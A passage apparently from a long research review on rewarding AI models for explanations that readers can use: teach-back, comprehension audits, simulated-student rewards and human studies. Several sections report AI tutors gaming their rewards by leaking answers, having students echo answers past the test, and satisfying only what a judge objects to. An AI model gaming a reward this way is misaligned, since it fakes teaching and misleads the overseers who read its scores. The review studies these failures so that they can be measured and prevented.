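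Training could also copy the delay between the explanation and the test. The Delft figures suggest that an explanation can look about twice as useful when readers are tested right after reading as when they are tested a few days later. The difference matters most when readers have to manage without the explanation, but waiting days for each reward would slow training.

Other features of teach-back carry over less well. It is a conversation with one patient, and the nurse only has to make sure this father understands. The model's page has to work for analysts who never interact with the model. A model trained through conversations might learn to write a vague first explanation and rely on readers' questions to fill the gaps, which would be fine for a tutor but bad for a report.

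The deeper difference is the explainer's goal. Teach-back relies on the nurse wanting the child to get the right dose and using the check to find out whether her explanation worked. It doesn't have to work with a nurse who only wants the father to pass. If her pay depended on his answer, she could tell him exactly what to say, ask questions that contain the answer, or leave out the complicated parts so that nobody asked about them. Few nurses would do this, but training makes a model more likely to do whatever earns reward, including any of these. The clinical trials can't show how well teach-back would work under that incentive, because none rewarded clinicians for their patients' answers.

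### Checking people who work with AI

Two recent schemes ask people to explain work that AI may have helped them produce. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 that still let authors use AI but require a video of an author explaining each submitted paper. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

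The video requirement is easy to apply and should deter people who can't say anything sensible about their own paper. But the video is closer to a single round of teach-back with no follow-up question, because a reviewer can't interrupt a recording to ask what would happen if an assumption failed. An author could also rehearse an explanation without understanding the proof, much as a patient can repeat an instruction they don't understand.

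In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a much more demanding check for companies that develop advanced AI. They are concerned that AI now writes most of the new code at the leading companies, and that people approve more of it than they can read. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They would study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice.

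The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. The staff would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They could use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Auditors would follow up on anything that sounded rehearsed, since rehearsed answers wouldn't count as understanding. At least one person would have to be able to answer questions about each important aspect, though nobody would have to explain the AI model's behaviour beyond what the field already knows. If the team failed, it would have to pause development of that work and any release that depended on it until it had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its permission to release anything.

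Auditing everything would take far too long, so Bodkin and colleagues suggest sampling. If a fraction $f$ of a company's projects would fail, and auditors choose $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. But finding one failure doesn't show whether the problem is serious or minor, because 17 audits have about a 58 per cent chance of finding one even when the failure rate is 5 per cent. The auditors would need to look at how many projects failed, and how badly, before deciding that people had generally lost track of the work.

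Bodkin and colleagues haven't tested the audits. Their data come from open-source AI projects, where they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but it doesn't measure what anyone understands. The audits' design still addresses several weaknesses of teach-back, because the questions are unpredictable, the examiner is independent of the explainer, and the team can't avoid a topic by leaving it out.

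The audits also place responsibility differently. In teach-back, the clinician assumes that she explained an instruction badly if the patient can't repeat it. A research team that fails an audit has to remedy its own lack of understanding, although Bodkin and colleagues say that individuals shouldn't be punished. An audit alone doesn't show whether the AI system explained its work poorly or the team never read the explanation, so a developer couldn't use the grade directly as a reward for the system's explanations.

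## Using a weaker model in place of a human reader

Teach-back adds less than two minutes to a conversation with a patient, but even that would be too slow for training a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, researchers at Sakana AI had a model write 128,000 explanations, and the training algorithm needed a score for each one. If an analyst paid \$20 an hour took four hours per score, the scores would cost about \$10 million. The model also learned from each batch of 1,024 explanations before writing the next, so if readers took a day to score each of the 125 batches, training would take four months.

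The researchers used a second language model as the reader instead of a person. Training ran on one machine with eight graphics processors. Writing the explanations took more than 90 per cent of the time, so scoring them added little time.

A simulated reader has to be weak enough to fail some problems without an explanation. Otherwise its baseline would be 100 per cent, and no explanation could improve on that.

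### Rewarding a teacher for what a student finds likely

The Sakana AI researchers call the explaining model a teacher and the reader a student. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. The teacher sees a maths or programming problem together with its solution, and writes an explanation that leads from one to the other. Because it doesn't have to find the solution, a small model can do this even for problems it would usually get wrong.

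The student never attempts the problem. It reads the problem and the explanation, and the researchers calculate the probability that it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) of the known solution. The first part of the reward is

$$r_{\text{solution}} = \operatorname{avg}_k \log \pi_s(s_k \mid q, t, s_{<k}) + \alpha \min_k \log \pi_s(s_k \mid q, t, s_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the student, $q$ is the question, $t$ is the explanation, $s_k$ is the solution's $k$-th token and $s_{<k}$ is everything before it. The logarithm is 0 when the student gives a token a probability of 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. If a solution has four tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is −0.65. An explanation that raises the last probability to 0.5 brings the average up to −0.25. The second term, with $\alpha = 0.01$, adds a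 small penalty for the least likely token, because one baffling step in a long solution would barely change the average.

The student's probabilities also give more information than a pass-or-fail score. When no explanation in a group is good enough for the student to succeed, they can still show that one brought it closer than another.

A teacher could maximise this part of the reward by copying the solution into the explanation. The second part is there to prevent that. It compares what the teacher would write next, knowing the solution, with what the student would expect next, knowing only the question and the explanation so far:

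$$r_{\text{steps}} = \operatorname{avg}_k D_k + \alpha \max_k D_k$$

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, s, t_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_s(\cdot \mid q, t_{<k})\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's, and is zero when they are identical. Take the equation $3x + 7 = 43$, and suppose for simplicity that only two continuations are possible at each point. A teacher that can see the answer, 12, might begin "Try 12" with probability 0.9, while the student would give that opening a probability of 0.01. The divergence is then 3.8. If the teacher instead begins "Subtract 7 from both sides" with probability 0.9, and the student would give that 0.6, the divergence is only 0.2. The full reward is $r_{\text{solution}} - 3\,r_{\text{steps}}$, so it is highest when the student's probabilities are close to the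 teacher's at each step and the steps together make the solution likely.

To test the quality of the explanations, the researchers trained new student models on them (a process called distillation), then gave those models new problems without explanations. For comparison, they trained other student models on a set of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, after another group had filtered and cleaned up that reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two sets of competition maths and one of graduate-level science.

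| Student | Training text | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| 7B | Tidied DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| 7B | Teacher's explanations | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| 7B | Explanations from a teacher trained without $r_{\text{steps}}$ | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| 32B | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 53.2 |
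| 32B | Tidied DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
| 32B | Teacher's explanations | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 | 73.2 |

The lead over DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is small, just one problem out of 30 on AIME. But it's impressive that a teacher about a hundredth of the size did as well, and that its explanations also worked for a student more than four times as large as the one it had trained with. When the researchers cut the training text to 1,000 explanations, the lead grew to about five points for the small student and six for the large one. The second part of the reward is necessary. Without it, the teacher just repeated the solution, and its students did worse than students with no extra training (fourth row).

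Another experiment tested the reward more directly. The researchers had a teacher that hadn't yet had any reinforcement learning write 16 explanations of every problem. They sorted these by reward into 16 sets, so that the first set held the highest-scoring explanation of each problem and the last held the lowest, and trained one student on each set. The students' performance correlated with the reward rank of their sets at more than 0.89. So for this kind of student, the reward predicts fairly well how much an explanation will teach.

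It's much less clear that a person would learn more from these explanations. The second part of the reward favours steps to which a Qwen model assigns high probability, and a hospital analyst may find different steps natural. The teacher's explanations were also 39 per cent longer than the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning, partly because they included more checks. The extra length may suit a model learning from thousands of examples, but it could annoy a person who wants to finish quickly.

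### Finishing another model's reasoning

A developer can also interrupt a model halfway through a problem and have a weaker model take over. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained models this way. The first model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off at a random point between 30 and 90 per cent of its length, and a smaller model, which doesn't change during training, continues from there. If the smaller model reaches the right answer, the first model earns a transfer reward of 1, and otherwise 0. The total is

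$$R = a\,R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}} + t\,R_{\text{transfer}}$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the first model's own answer is right and $R_{\text{format}}$ depends on whether it set out its response properly. Lee and colleagues mostly used $a = 0.1$ and $t = 1$, so the first model earned ten times as much when the smaller model succeeded as when it succeeded itself.

They compared this with training on right answers and format alone. The table shows how often a single response was right and how often the most common answer among 64 responses was right. The second number is high when a model reaches the right answer consistently.

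| Test | One response, answers only | One response, transfer reward | Most common of 64, answers only | Most common of 64, transfer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.4 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| AMC23 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| MATH-500, Llama model | 50.0 | 45.0 | 59.8 | 63.4 |

The first four rows are for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, which improved on every test. On MATH-500, it matched the final accuracy of ordinary training in about 40 per cent of the steps, although the smaller model added roughly 7 per cent to the computing for each step. The Llama model became more consistent, but its single responses were right less often.

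Late in ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, the first model's accuracy stayed steady, but the smaller model became less able to finish the first model's reasoning. A model can therefore keep getting problems right while its working becomes less useful to others. The transfer reward prevented this, at least when Lee and colleagues tested it with the same Qwen model that had supplied the rewards.

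The choice of reader also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues emphasise that even a very small Qwen reader gave good results when they trained the Qwen model. But when they used a Llama reader, 74.0 per cent of single responses on MATH-500 were right, which is worse than with training on answers alone, and the most common answer was right 82.0 per cent of the time, which is about the same. If the benefit disappears when the reader comes from a different model family, it may not carry over to people, who are much less like Qwen than Llama is. This was only one comparison, so the result could be a fluke.

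### Do more accurate models help weaker ones more?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a similar handover to compare existing models without training any. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning, one from each of 12 openly available models on each of 7,033 problems in maths, science and logic. They gave a much weaker model the opening of a piece of reasoning, recorded whether it reached the right answer, and repeated this with longer and longer openings. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems all 12 models had solved.

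If $\mu(x)$ is the share of problems that the weak models solve after seeing the first $x$ per cent of the reasoning, the main measure, transfer utility, is the average over all the lengths $X$ that they tried:

$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu(x)$$

Suppose the weak models solve 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of problems after seeing a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the reasoning. The transfer utility is then 50 per cent. Another model's reasoning that leaves them at 20 per cent until the last quarter, then raises them to 80, scores only 35 per cent, even though the weak models do equally well in the end. A second measure is how evenly the first successes are spread across the reasoning. It is low when they cluster at one point, for example because the reasoning states the answer at the start.

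Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and its transfer utility, which is how much it helps weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81 per cent, but ranked eleventh out of 12 on this measure. OpenReasoning-32B ranked second for transfer utility, with an accuracy of 58 per cent.

Their conclusion that the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility is too strong. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 shared third place for accuracy and ranked first and third for transfer utility. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks on the two measures is only about −0.17. The published correlation has a narrow margin of error, from −0.42 to −0.36, but this can't include the uncertainty from having only 12 models. A safer conclusion is that higher accuracy doesn't make a model's reasoning more useful to a weaker reader, and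 may make it less useful.

The researchers checked whether length or early mention of the answer could explain the differences between models. Longer reasoning helped weak models more (a correlation of 0.68), but after they adjusted for length, the correlation with accuracy was still −0.37 and the models' ranking for transfer utility was largely the same. Some reasoning might also have helped only because it mentioned the answer early, so they recalculated transfer utility using only the text before the right answer first appeared. The new rankings agreed with the old ones at 0.84 on average and 0.61 in the worst case. The rankings also stayed similar when a somewhat stronger model did the reading.

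Helpful reasoning was also easier to check, at least in maths. When a weak model judged whether answers were right, the answers it marked wrong were more often actually wrong if they came from models with high transfer utility. On the science questions, this relationship disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because small models lack the scientific knowledge needed to detect false claims.

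On problems that every model had solved, scores from two reward models trained on people's preferences were almost uncorrelated with transfer utility (−0.09 and −0.08). Training on these scores would therefore do almost nothing to make a model's reasoning easier to use.

Roytburg and colleagues didn't test any people, and the raw reasoning they studied is closer to rough notes than to a written explanation. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated how well they understood DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning at 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.55 for summaries of it. Yet the same model's raw reasoning ranked third for helping weak models. These are only ratings of understanding, but a weak model seems much better able than a person to use several thousand words of such notes.

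### Testing explanations on people

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested explanations on people, then tried to turn what they learned into a reward. Participants answered a question, read a model's short explanation of its own answer, and answered again. The researchers labelled an explanation useful if the participant was wrong before reading it and right afterwards, and not useful if the participant was wrong afterwards. If the participant was right both times, they labelled it unsure.

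On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take a few steps of reasoning, 18 per cent of explanations were useful, 35 per cent were not and 47 per cent were classed as unsure. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, 15 per cent were useful and 55 per cent were not. Whether the model had answered correctly was almost unrelated to whether its explanation was useful. T5-large, the most accurate of the three models, had the highest share of explanations that weren't useful.

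The results for StrategyQA are better than they appear, because an explanation can't correct people who are already right. Among the questions that people initially got wrong, explanations led to the right answer at least a third of the time. But each question has only two possible answers, so anyone who abandons a wrong answer will be right. For example, one question asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. People changed their answer to the correct "yes" after reading an explanation that counted as useful, even though it dated the start of the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early.

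Joshi and colleagues then wrote new questions with the help of GPT-3 and had people check them. Some rephrased the original question, some reversed its answer, and some needed similar reasoning. For example, an explanation of why fruit rich in vitamin C can be bad for your health should also help someone decide whether oranges can be. The new questions are mostly easier than the transfer case at the second hospital, but they serve the same purpose. People did better on them after reading a useful explanation of the original question, and often did worse after reading one that wasn't useful.

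To use this as a reward, the researchers replaced the person with small language models. For each new question, an explanation scores

- 1 if the simulated reader is wrong without the explanation and right with it
- 0 if it is right both times
- −1 if it is wrong with the explanation.

The explanation's final score is the most common of these values across its new questions. This score had an association of 0.23 with usefulness to people, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (one thing completely determines the other). That is low, but the association was only 0.04 for both the model's accuracy and the similarity between its explanation and one written by a person.

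Joshi and colleagues trained T5-large with this reward and tested its explanations on people again. The share of useful explanations rose from 15.1 to 17.0 per cent, and the share that weren't useful fell from 44.1 to 40.2 per cent. The model's own accuracy fell by two points. They note that a more accurate simulated reader would probably lead to larger gains.

These are small improvements in models that are now very old. The experiment is still valuable because it covered every step, from a simulated reader to a trained model to human readers, and showed that most of the benefit didn't reach the human readers. Shu and colleagues' predictor, trained on thousands of human judgements, raised people's accuracy by much more. The tasks and models were very different, but a simulated reader probably works better when developers train it on what people actually do.

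In a more recent experiment, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025, *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*) had 118 people discuss strategies with a language model for solving a problem and then implement a whole solution without it. Models with better benchmark scores generally led to better results, but the relationship was inconsistent and had significant outliers. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing knowledge on to people is a separate ability that developers need to train for, which fits with what Joshi and colleagues found for much weaker models. The experiment comes close to measuring what a reproduction reward would measure, although nobody used its results to train a model.

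### When help makes people worse on their own

AI help can also leave people less able to work alone than they would have been without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other did so without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalised for wrong answers.

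| Last three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the assistant, so more of them stayed in the AI group. When the second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant in the second experiment, though it was in the reading experiment.

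How people used the assistant seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without the assistant. The groups had similar scores on the first test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted hints may have been more motivated. The researchers also tested everyone immediately after one short session, so the effect might fade within hours or build up over months.

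Whether this assistant earned a reward would depend on when the developer tested people. People with the assistant solved more of the early problems, which would have produced a positive reward, but they did worse than the baseline on the last three, without it, so a reward based on those would have been negative. Macina and colleagues' simulated student also works alone at the end, but a model doesn't get used to easy answers and stop putting effort into fractions.

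### Where simulated readers differ from people

Memory is one of the clearest differences between a model and a human reader. The Sakana AI teacher could write explanations of up to about 16,000 tokens, and its student could use a detail from the first line as easily as one from the last. An analyst who reached the end of an explanation that long would have to go back to find the early detail. Macina and colleagues also mention in their limitations that language models lack people's working memory. People also forget over days. The Delft patients had lost much of what they could recall within four days, but a model given the same text again will do as well four days later. *StudentSim* leaves modelling how students retain and forget knowledge to future work.

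Unlike people, models don't skip text or problems out of fatigue or boredom. This probably makes long explanations look better than they are. Roytburg and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped weak models more, so a developer who trained on that signal could end up with explanations that few people would finish. A penalty for length would help, but the developer would need results from people to know how large to make it.

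Simulated students may also learn too easily. In *StudentSim*, simulated students trained on real students' records corrected 92 per cent of their maths mistakes after reading a tutor's guidance. The researchers counted this as a success because the guidance was meant to lead to the right answer, but they didn't compare the rate with how often the real students would have corrected the same mistakes. If nearly every explanation works on the simulated student, the reward can't distinguish good explanations from adequate ones.

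Prior knowledge causes more trouble, because a developer can't easily remove it. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can't forget a method it has learned, even when told to behave like a beginner. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated primary school pupils. Each pupil had a profile of what it knew and misunderstood, and the researchers chose conversations where it had departed from this profile at least once. In two of the three lessons, the pupil knew too much in more than half of the departures, for instance subtracting correctly when it was supposed to make a particular mistake. In the third lesson, 37 per cent of departures were of this kind.

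Testing the simulated pupil with single questions can understate the problem. When Xu and colleagues repeated the teachers' questions from the subtraction lesson in isolation, the original model made the same kind of slip 62 per cent of the time. When they included the earlier conversation, the rate was 70 to 90 per cent, depending on how they presented it. More capable models generally stayed in character better, but longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

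A reader who knows too much makes incomplete explanations look complete. Suppose the page about readmissions doesn't define a readmission. A language model has read many hospital reports and will probably assume a return within 30 days, as the explaining model did, so it gets 12 per cent. An analyst whose hospital counts returns within 28 days gets a different figure. A very small model avoids some of this, but it may still know the convention and also fail at arithmetic the analyst could do in her head.

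Training a model on human records helps it predict what a person will do, but how much it helps depends on the subject. In *StudentSim*, GPT-5.4 saw a chess player's past games and correctly predicted the player's next move 23 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a much smaller model trained on the records. For students' answers to multiple-choice maths questions, the figures were closer, at 61 and 64 per cent.

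The explaining model and a simulated reader can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both accept a given false claim with probability

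$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accepted 20 per cent of false claims and their errors were independent, both models would accept the same 4 per cent of false claims. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, that overlap would be 9.8 per cent.

Choosing a reader from a different model family did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested it with 15 models. They used simple classifiers to infer each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly. A more accurate reader would help more. In the invented example, halving both error rates to 10 per cent would cut the shared errors to 4.2 per cent at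 the same correlation. But a more accurate reader is also more likely to solve the problem without the explanation, which defeats the purpose of using a weak one.

As with human readers, if the reader only has to match the explaining model's figure, the explaining model isn't penalized for a mistake they both make. Macina and colleagues suggest training with several different simulated students, so that a tutor can't adapt to the weaknesses of one. This should help with quirks of a single model. To find mistakes and assumptions that all the models share, a developer would have to give some of the same pages to human analysts and look closely at those whose figures every model could reproduce but the analysts couldn't.

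## How a model can raise the reward without explaining anything

The easiest way to help someone reach the right answer is to tell them what it is. If the developer checks only the figure that the hospital's analyst hands in, a page that contains only the answer, 12 per cent, earns full reward. Most of the evidence on this kind of answer leakage comes from AI tutors, which obviously fail when they do the student's homework.

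### A tutor that gave the answer away

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a model with seven billion parameters to tutor a simulated student through maths problems, in conversations of up to 16 turns. Afterwards the student tried the same problem several times, with everything the tutor had said still in front of it. If the student makes $K$ attempts, $\hat{s}^{(k)}$ is its answer on attempt $k$ and $s$ is the right answer, its success rate is

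$$r_{\text{sol}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\hat{s}^{(k)} = s]$$

The researchers also had another language model judge each conversation. They asked it twice whether the tutor had leaked the solution and twice whether the tutor had been helpful in the way a good teacher is. The score $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if the judge approved all four times and 0 otherwise. The full reward is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

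so a tutor keeps the whole success rate if the judge approves, and loses a penalty of $\lambda$ if it doesn't. The researchers trained separate tutors with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems, using a different model to detect leaks.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
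| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| $\lambda = 1.0$ | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training roughly tripled both the student's improvement and the leaks. A developer who looked only at improvement would have picked this tutor, the worst teacher in the table. The largest penalty nearly eliminated leaks but reduced improvement by 15 points. The results in between don't change steadily as the penalty rises (the tutor with a penalty of 1.25 beat the one with 1.0 on both measures), so some of the differences are probably chance.

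Some arithmetic shows how large the penalty has to be. Suppose that honest guidance would leave the student with a success rate of $p$, that telling it the answer would raise this to 1, and that the judge notices a leak with probability $d$. Telling then earns $1 - d\lambda$ on average and guiding earns $p$, so telling pays whenever

$$d\lambda < 1 - p$$

If $p$ is 0.4, a penalty of 0.5 is too small even if the judge notices every leak. A penalty of 1.5 is large enough if the judge notices more than 40 per cent of leaks. On a harder problem, where $p$ is only 0.1, the judge has to notice more than 60 per cent for the same penalty to work. The incentive to leak is therefore strongest on the problems where the student most needs a good explanation.

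A developer can't just make the penalty very large, because a tutor can also avoid leaks by being unhelpful. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the student's success from the reward and trained on the judge's verdict alone, leaks fell to 3.4 per cent, but the student improved by only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor.

A leak is also hard to define. Tutors trained with low penalties often used fragments of the answer, such as asking the student "2+3=?" when that was the only step left. Macina and colleagues later tested a tutor from this study and found that it handed over the solution in 83 per cent of conversations. They found a rate of 93 per cent for the model it was trained from, whereas the original study had found 29 per cent. Their much stricter definition probably explains most of the gap. It counts a tutor as handing over the solution if it names the key method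 before the student has attempted anything, or asks a question that performs the decisive step. By this definition, the earlier training achieved rather little, and it may mainly have taught the tutor to avoid the particular things its judge objected to. The restraint may not carry over to less cooperative students either, since the same tutor often gave in when simulated students pressed it for the answer in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026).

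### Making the answer worthless

In that study, the penalty worked against the rest of the reward, because telling the student the answer raised its score. Macina and colleagues tried to remove the conflict by changing the test. Their student attempts a transfer case with the tutor's words hidden, and they give no reward to a tutor that says something false or hands over the solution. One of their problems asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. The transfer case asks the same about 34,034, where the sum is 50, so knowing only the first answer doesn't help the student.

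A judge decides on each refusal by a majority of three votes, and a refused tutor gets −0.2. The earlier comparison, in which the researchers removed one condition at a time from the training of their smallest tutor (four billion parameters), suggests that the refusals are still necessary once the answer is worthless.

| Version | Gain on transfer cases | Conversations that handed over the solution |
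|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.25 | 31% |
| No refusals | 0.23 | 61% |
| Test on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% |

Without the refusals, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, and the student's gain hardly changed. The low figure in the last row is unreliable because that tutor's private reasoning often ran past its limit. As a result, 27 per cent of its turns reached the student blank and couldn't have given away the solution.

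A larger tutor, with 14 billion parameters, gave away the solution in 98 per cent of conversations before training and 32 per cent afterwards, but the student's gain rose only from 0.19 to 0.21.

A student can still benefit from being told the solution, partly because the test hides only the tutor's turns. During development, the researchers saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which put it in the student's own notes. They call this answer-echo laundering. A copied method is useful for the next problem, unlike a repeated answer. The student also makes progress by itself during a conversation, whatever the tutor does. Macina and colleagues conclude that this student reaches a gain of about 0.24 whether it constructs the solution or copies it.

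That may be true of a language model but not of people. In the experiments with GPT-5 described earlier, people who mainly asked for answers later solved fewer problems alone than people who asked for hints. If copying harms human learners but not the simulated one, the refusals account for an effect on human learning that this reward can't measure. They also suit tutoring better than reporting. A tutor that lays out the whole method has done the student's thinking, but the hospital's analyst needs the whole method on the page. The developer should object to her page only if it lets her get the figure without using the method.

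### Why a habit that costs nothing survives

Training removes only behaviour that gets less reward than the alternatives, so it can leave a tutor handing over solutions even when this brings the tutor no extra reward.

Suppose a tutor either tells, with probability $p$, or guides, with probability $1-p$, and that a single parameter $\theta$ sets the balance through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If telling earns $R_T$ on average and guiding earns $R_G$, the average reward is $J = pR_T + (1-p)R_G$, and its slope is

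$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(R_T - R_G)$$

Training moves $\theta$ in whichever direction raises $J$. When both behaviours earn 0.24, the slope is zero for every value of $p$, so a tutor that starts out telling 60 per cent of the time stays near 60 per cent, apart from random drift. Language models do start out telling, because their earlier training rewarded them for answering questions. If the developer withholds the reward for telling, $R_T$ becomes −0.2, the slope becomes $0.6 \times 0.4 \times (-0.44) \approx -0.11$, and telling declines.

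This also explains why a penalty of 0.2 was enough here, when the earlier study needed much larger ones. No other part of the reward worked against the penalty, and Macina and colleagues could use the same setting for every tutor from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

The argument applies to any behaviour that doesn't affect the reader's success. Encouraging remarks rose only from 1.7 to 2.0 per cent of the largest tutor's moves during training, because encouragement doesn't improve the simulated student's performance. Likewise, if a model habitually sounds more certain than it should, and this neither helps nor hinders the analyst's calculation, a reproduction reward won't correct the habit.

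The comparison used one size of tutor and one simulated student, with a single training run per version. The general idea is better supported than the exact percentages, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the student. A different student could change whether telling and guiding earn the same reward.

The refusals also have a drawback, because they rely on a model reading the conversation and rating whether the tutor handed over the solution. That is a narrower question than whether the tutor was helpful, and a judge can probably answer it more reliably. But after training, the smallest tutor still handed over the solution in nearly a third of conversations, and the largest did so in 9 per cent, the same as before.

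### Measuring an explanation that gives away its answer

Sometimes a developer has no transfer case, for example because the reader's task is to predict what the model answered. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a way to account for leakage in that situation. The reader, usually a small language model, predicts the answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it predicts correctly from the explanation alone, the explanation leaks the answer.

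Let $a_i$ be 1 if the reader is right about example $i$ with both the question and the explanation, and let $b_i$ be 1 if it is right with only the question. If $n_0$ explanations don't leak and $n_1$ do, the score is

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{not leaking}} (a_i - b_i) + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{leaking}} (a_i - b_i)\right)$$

It averages the improvement within each group, then gives the two groups equal weight. Here is an invented example with 100 explanations:

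| | Number | Right from the question alone | Right with the explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 60% | 100% | +40 points |
| Not leaking | 10 | 60% | 30% | −30 points |

With the explanations, the reader is right 93 per cent of the time, an average improvement of 33 points. But the adjusted score is only $(40 - 30)/2 = 5$ points, because the explanations that didn't give the answer away tended to mislead the reader.

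Something similar happened in the real tests when one model explained its judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. Its explanations let the reader predict its answers 93.7 per cent of the time, but their adjusted score was −15.8 points. Explanations written by people scored 4.3 points on that task and 14.7 on a set of common-sense questions.

A good reason for an answer usually reveals the answer, so Hase and colleagues were right not to treat leakage as a fault in itself. They estimated that 85 per cent of the human explanations of the common-sense questions leaked the answer, as did 97 per cent of those about pairs of sentences. A developer who penalized every leak would penalize most good explanations too.

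Going back to ratings wouldn't avoid the problem. When Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations out of five, the best predictor of the rating was whether the explanation leaked. Leaking explanations scored only slightly higher (3.21 against 3.02 for the pairs of sentences, and 2.58 against 2.44 for the common-sense questions), but the adjusted score had no clear relationship with the ratings.

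They also tried training on a version of the idea. If $x$ is the question, $e$ the explanation, $\hat{y}$ the model's answer and $P$ the probability the reader gives that answer, the reward was

$$\alpha\,P(\hat{y} \mid x, e) - (1-\alpha)\,P(\hat{y} \mid e)$$

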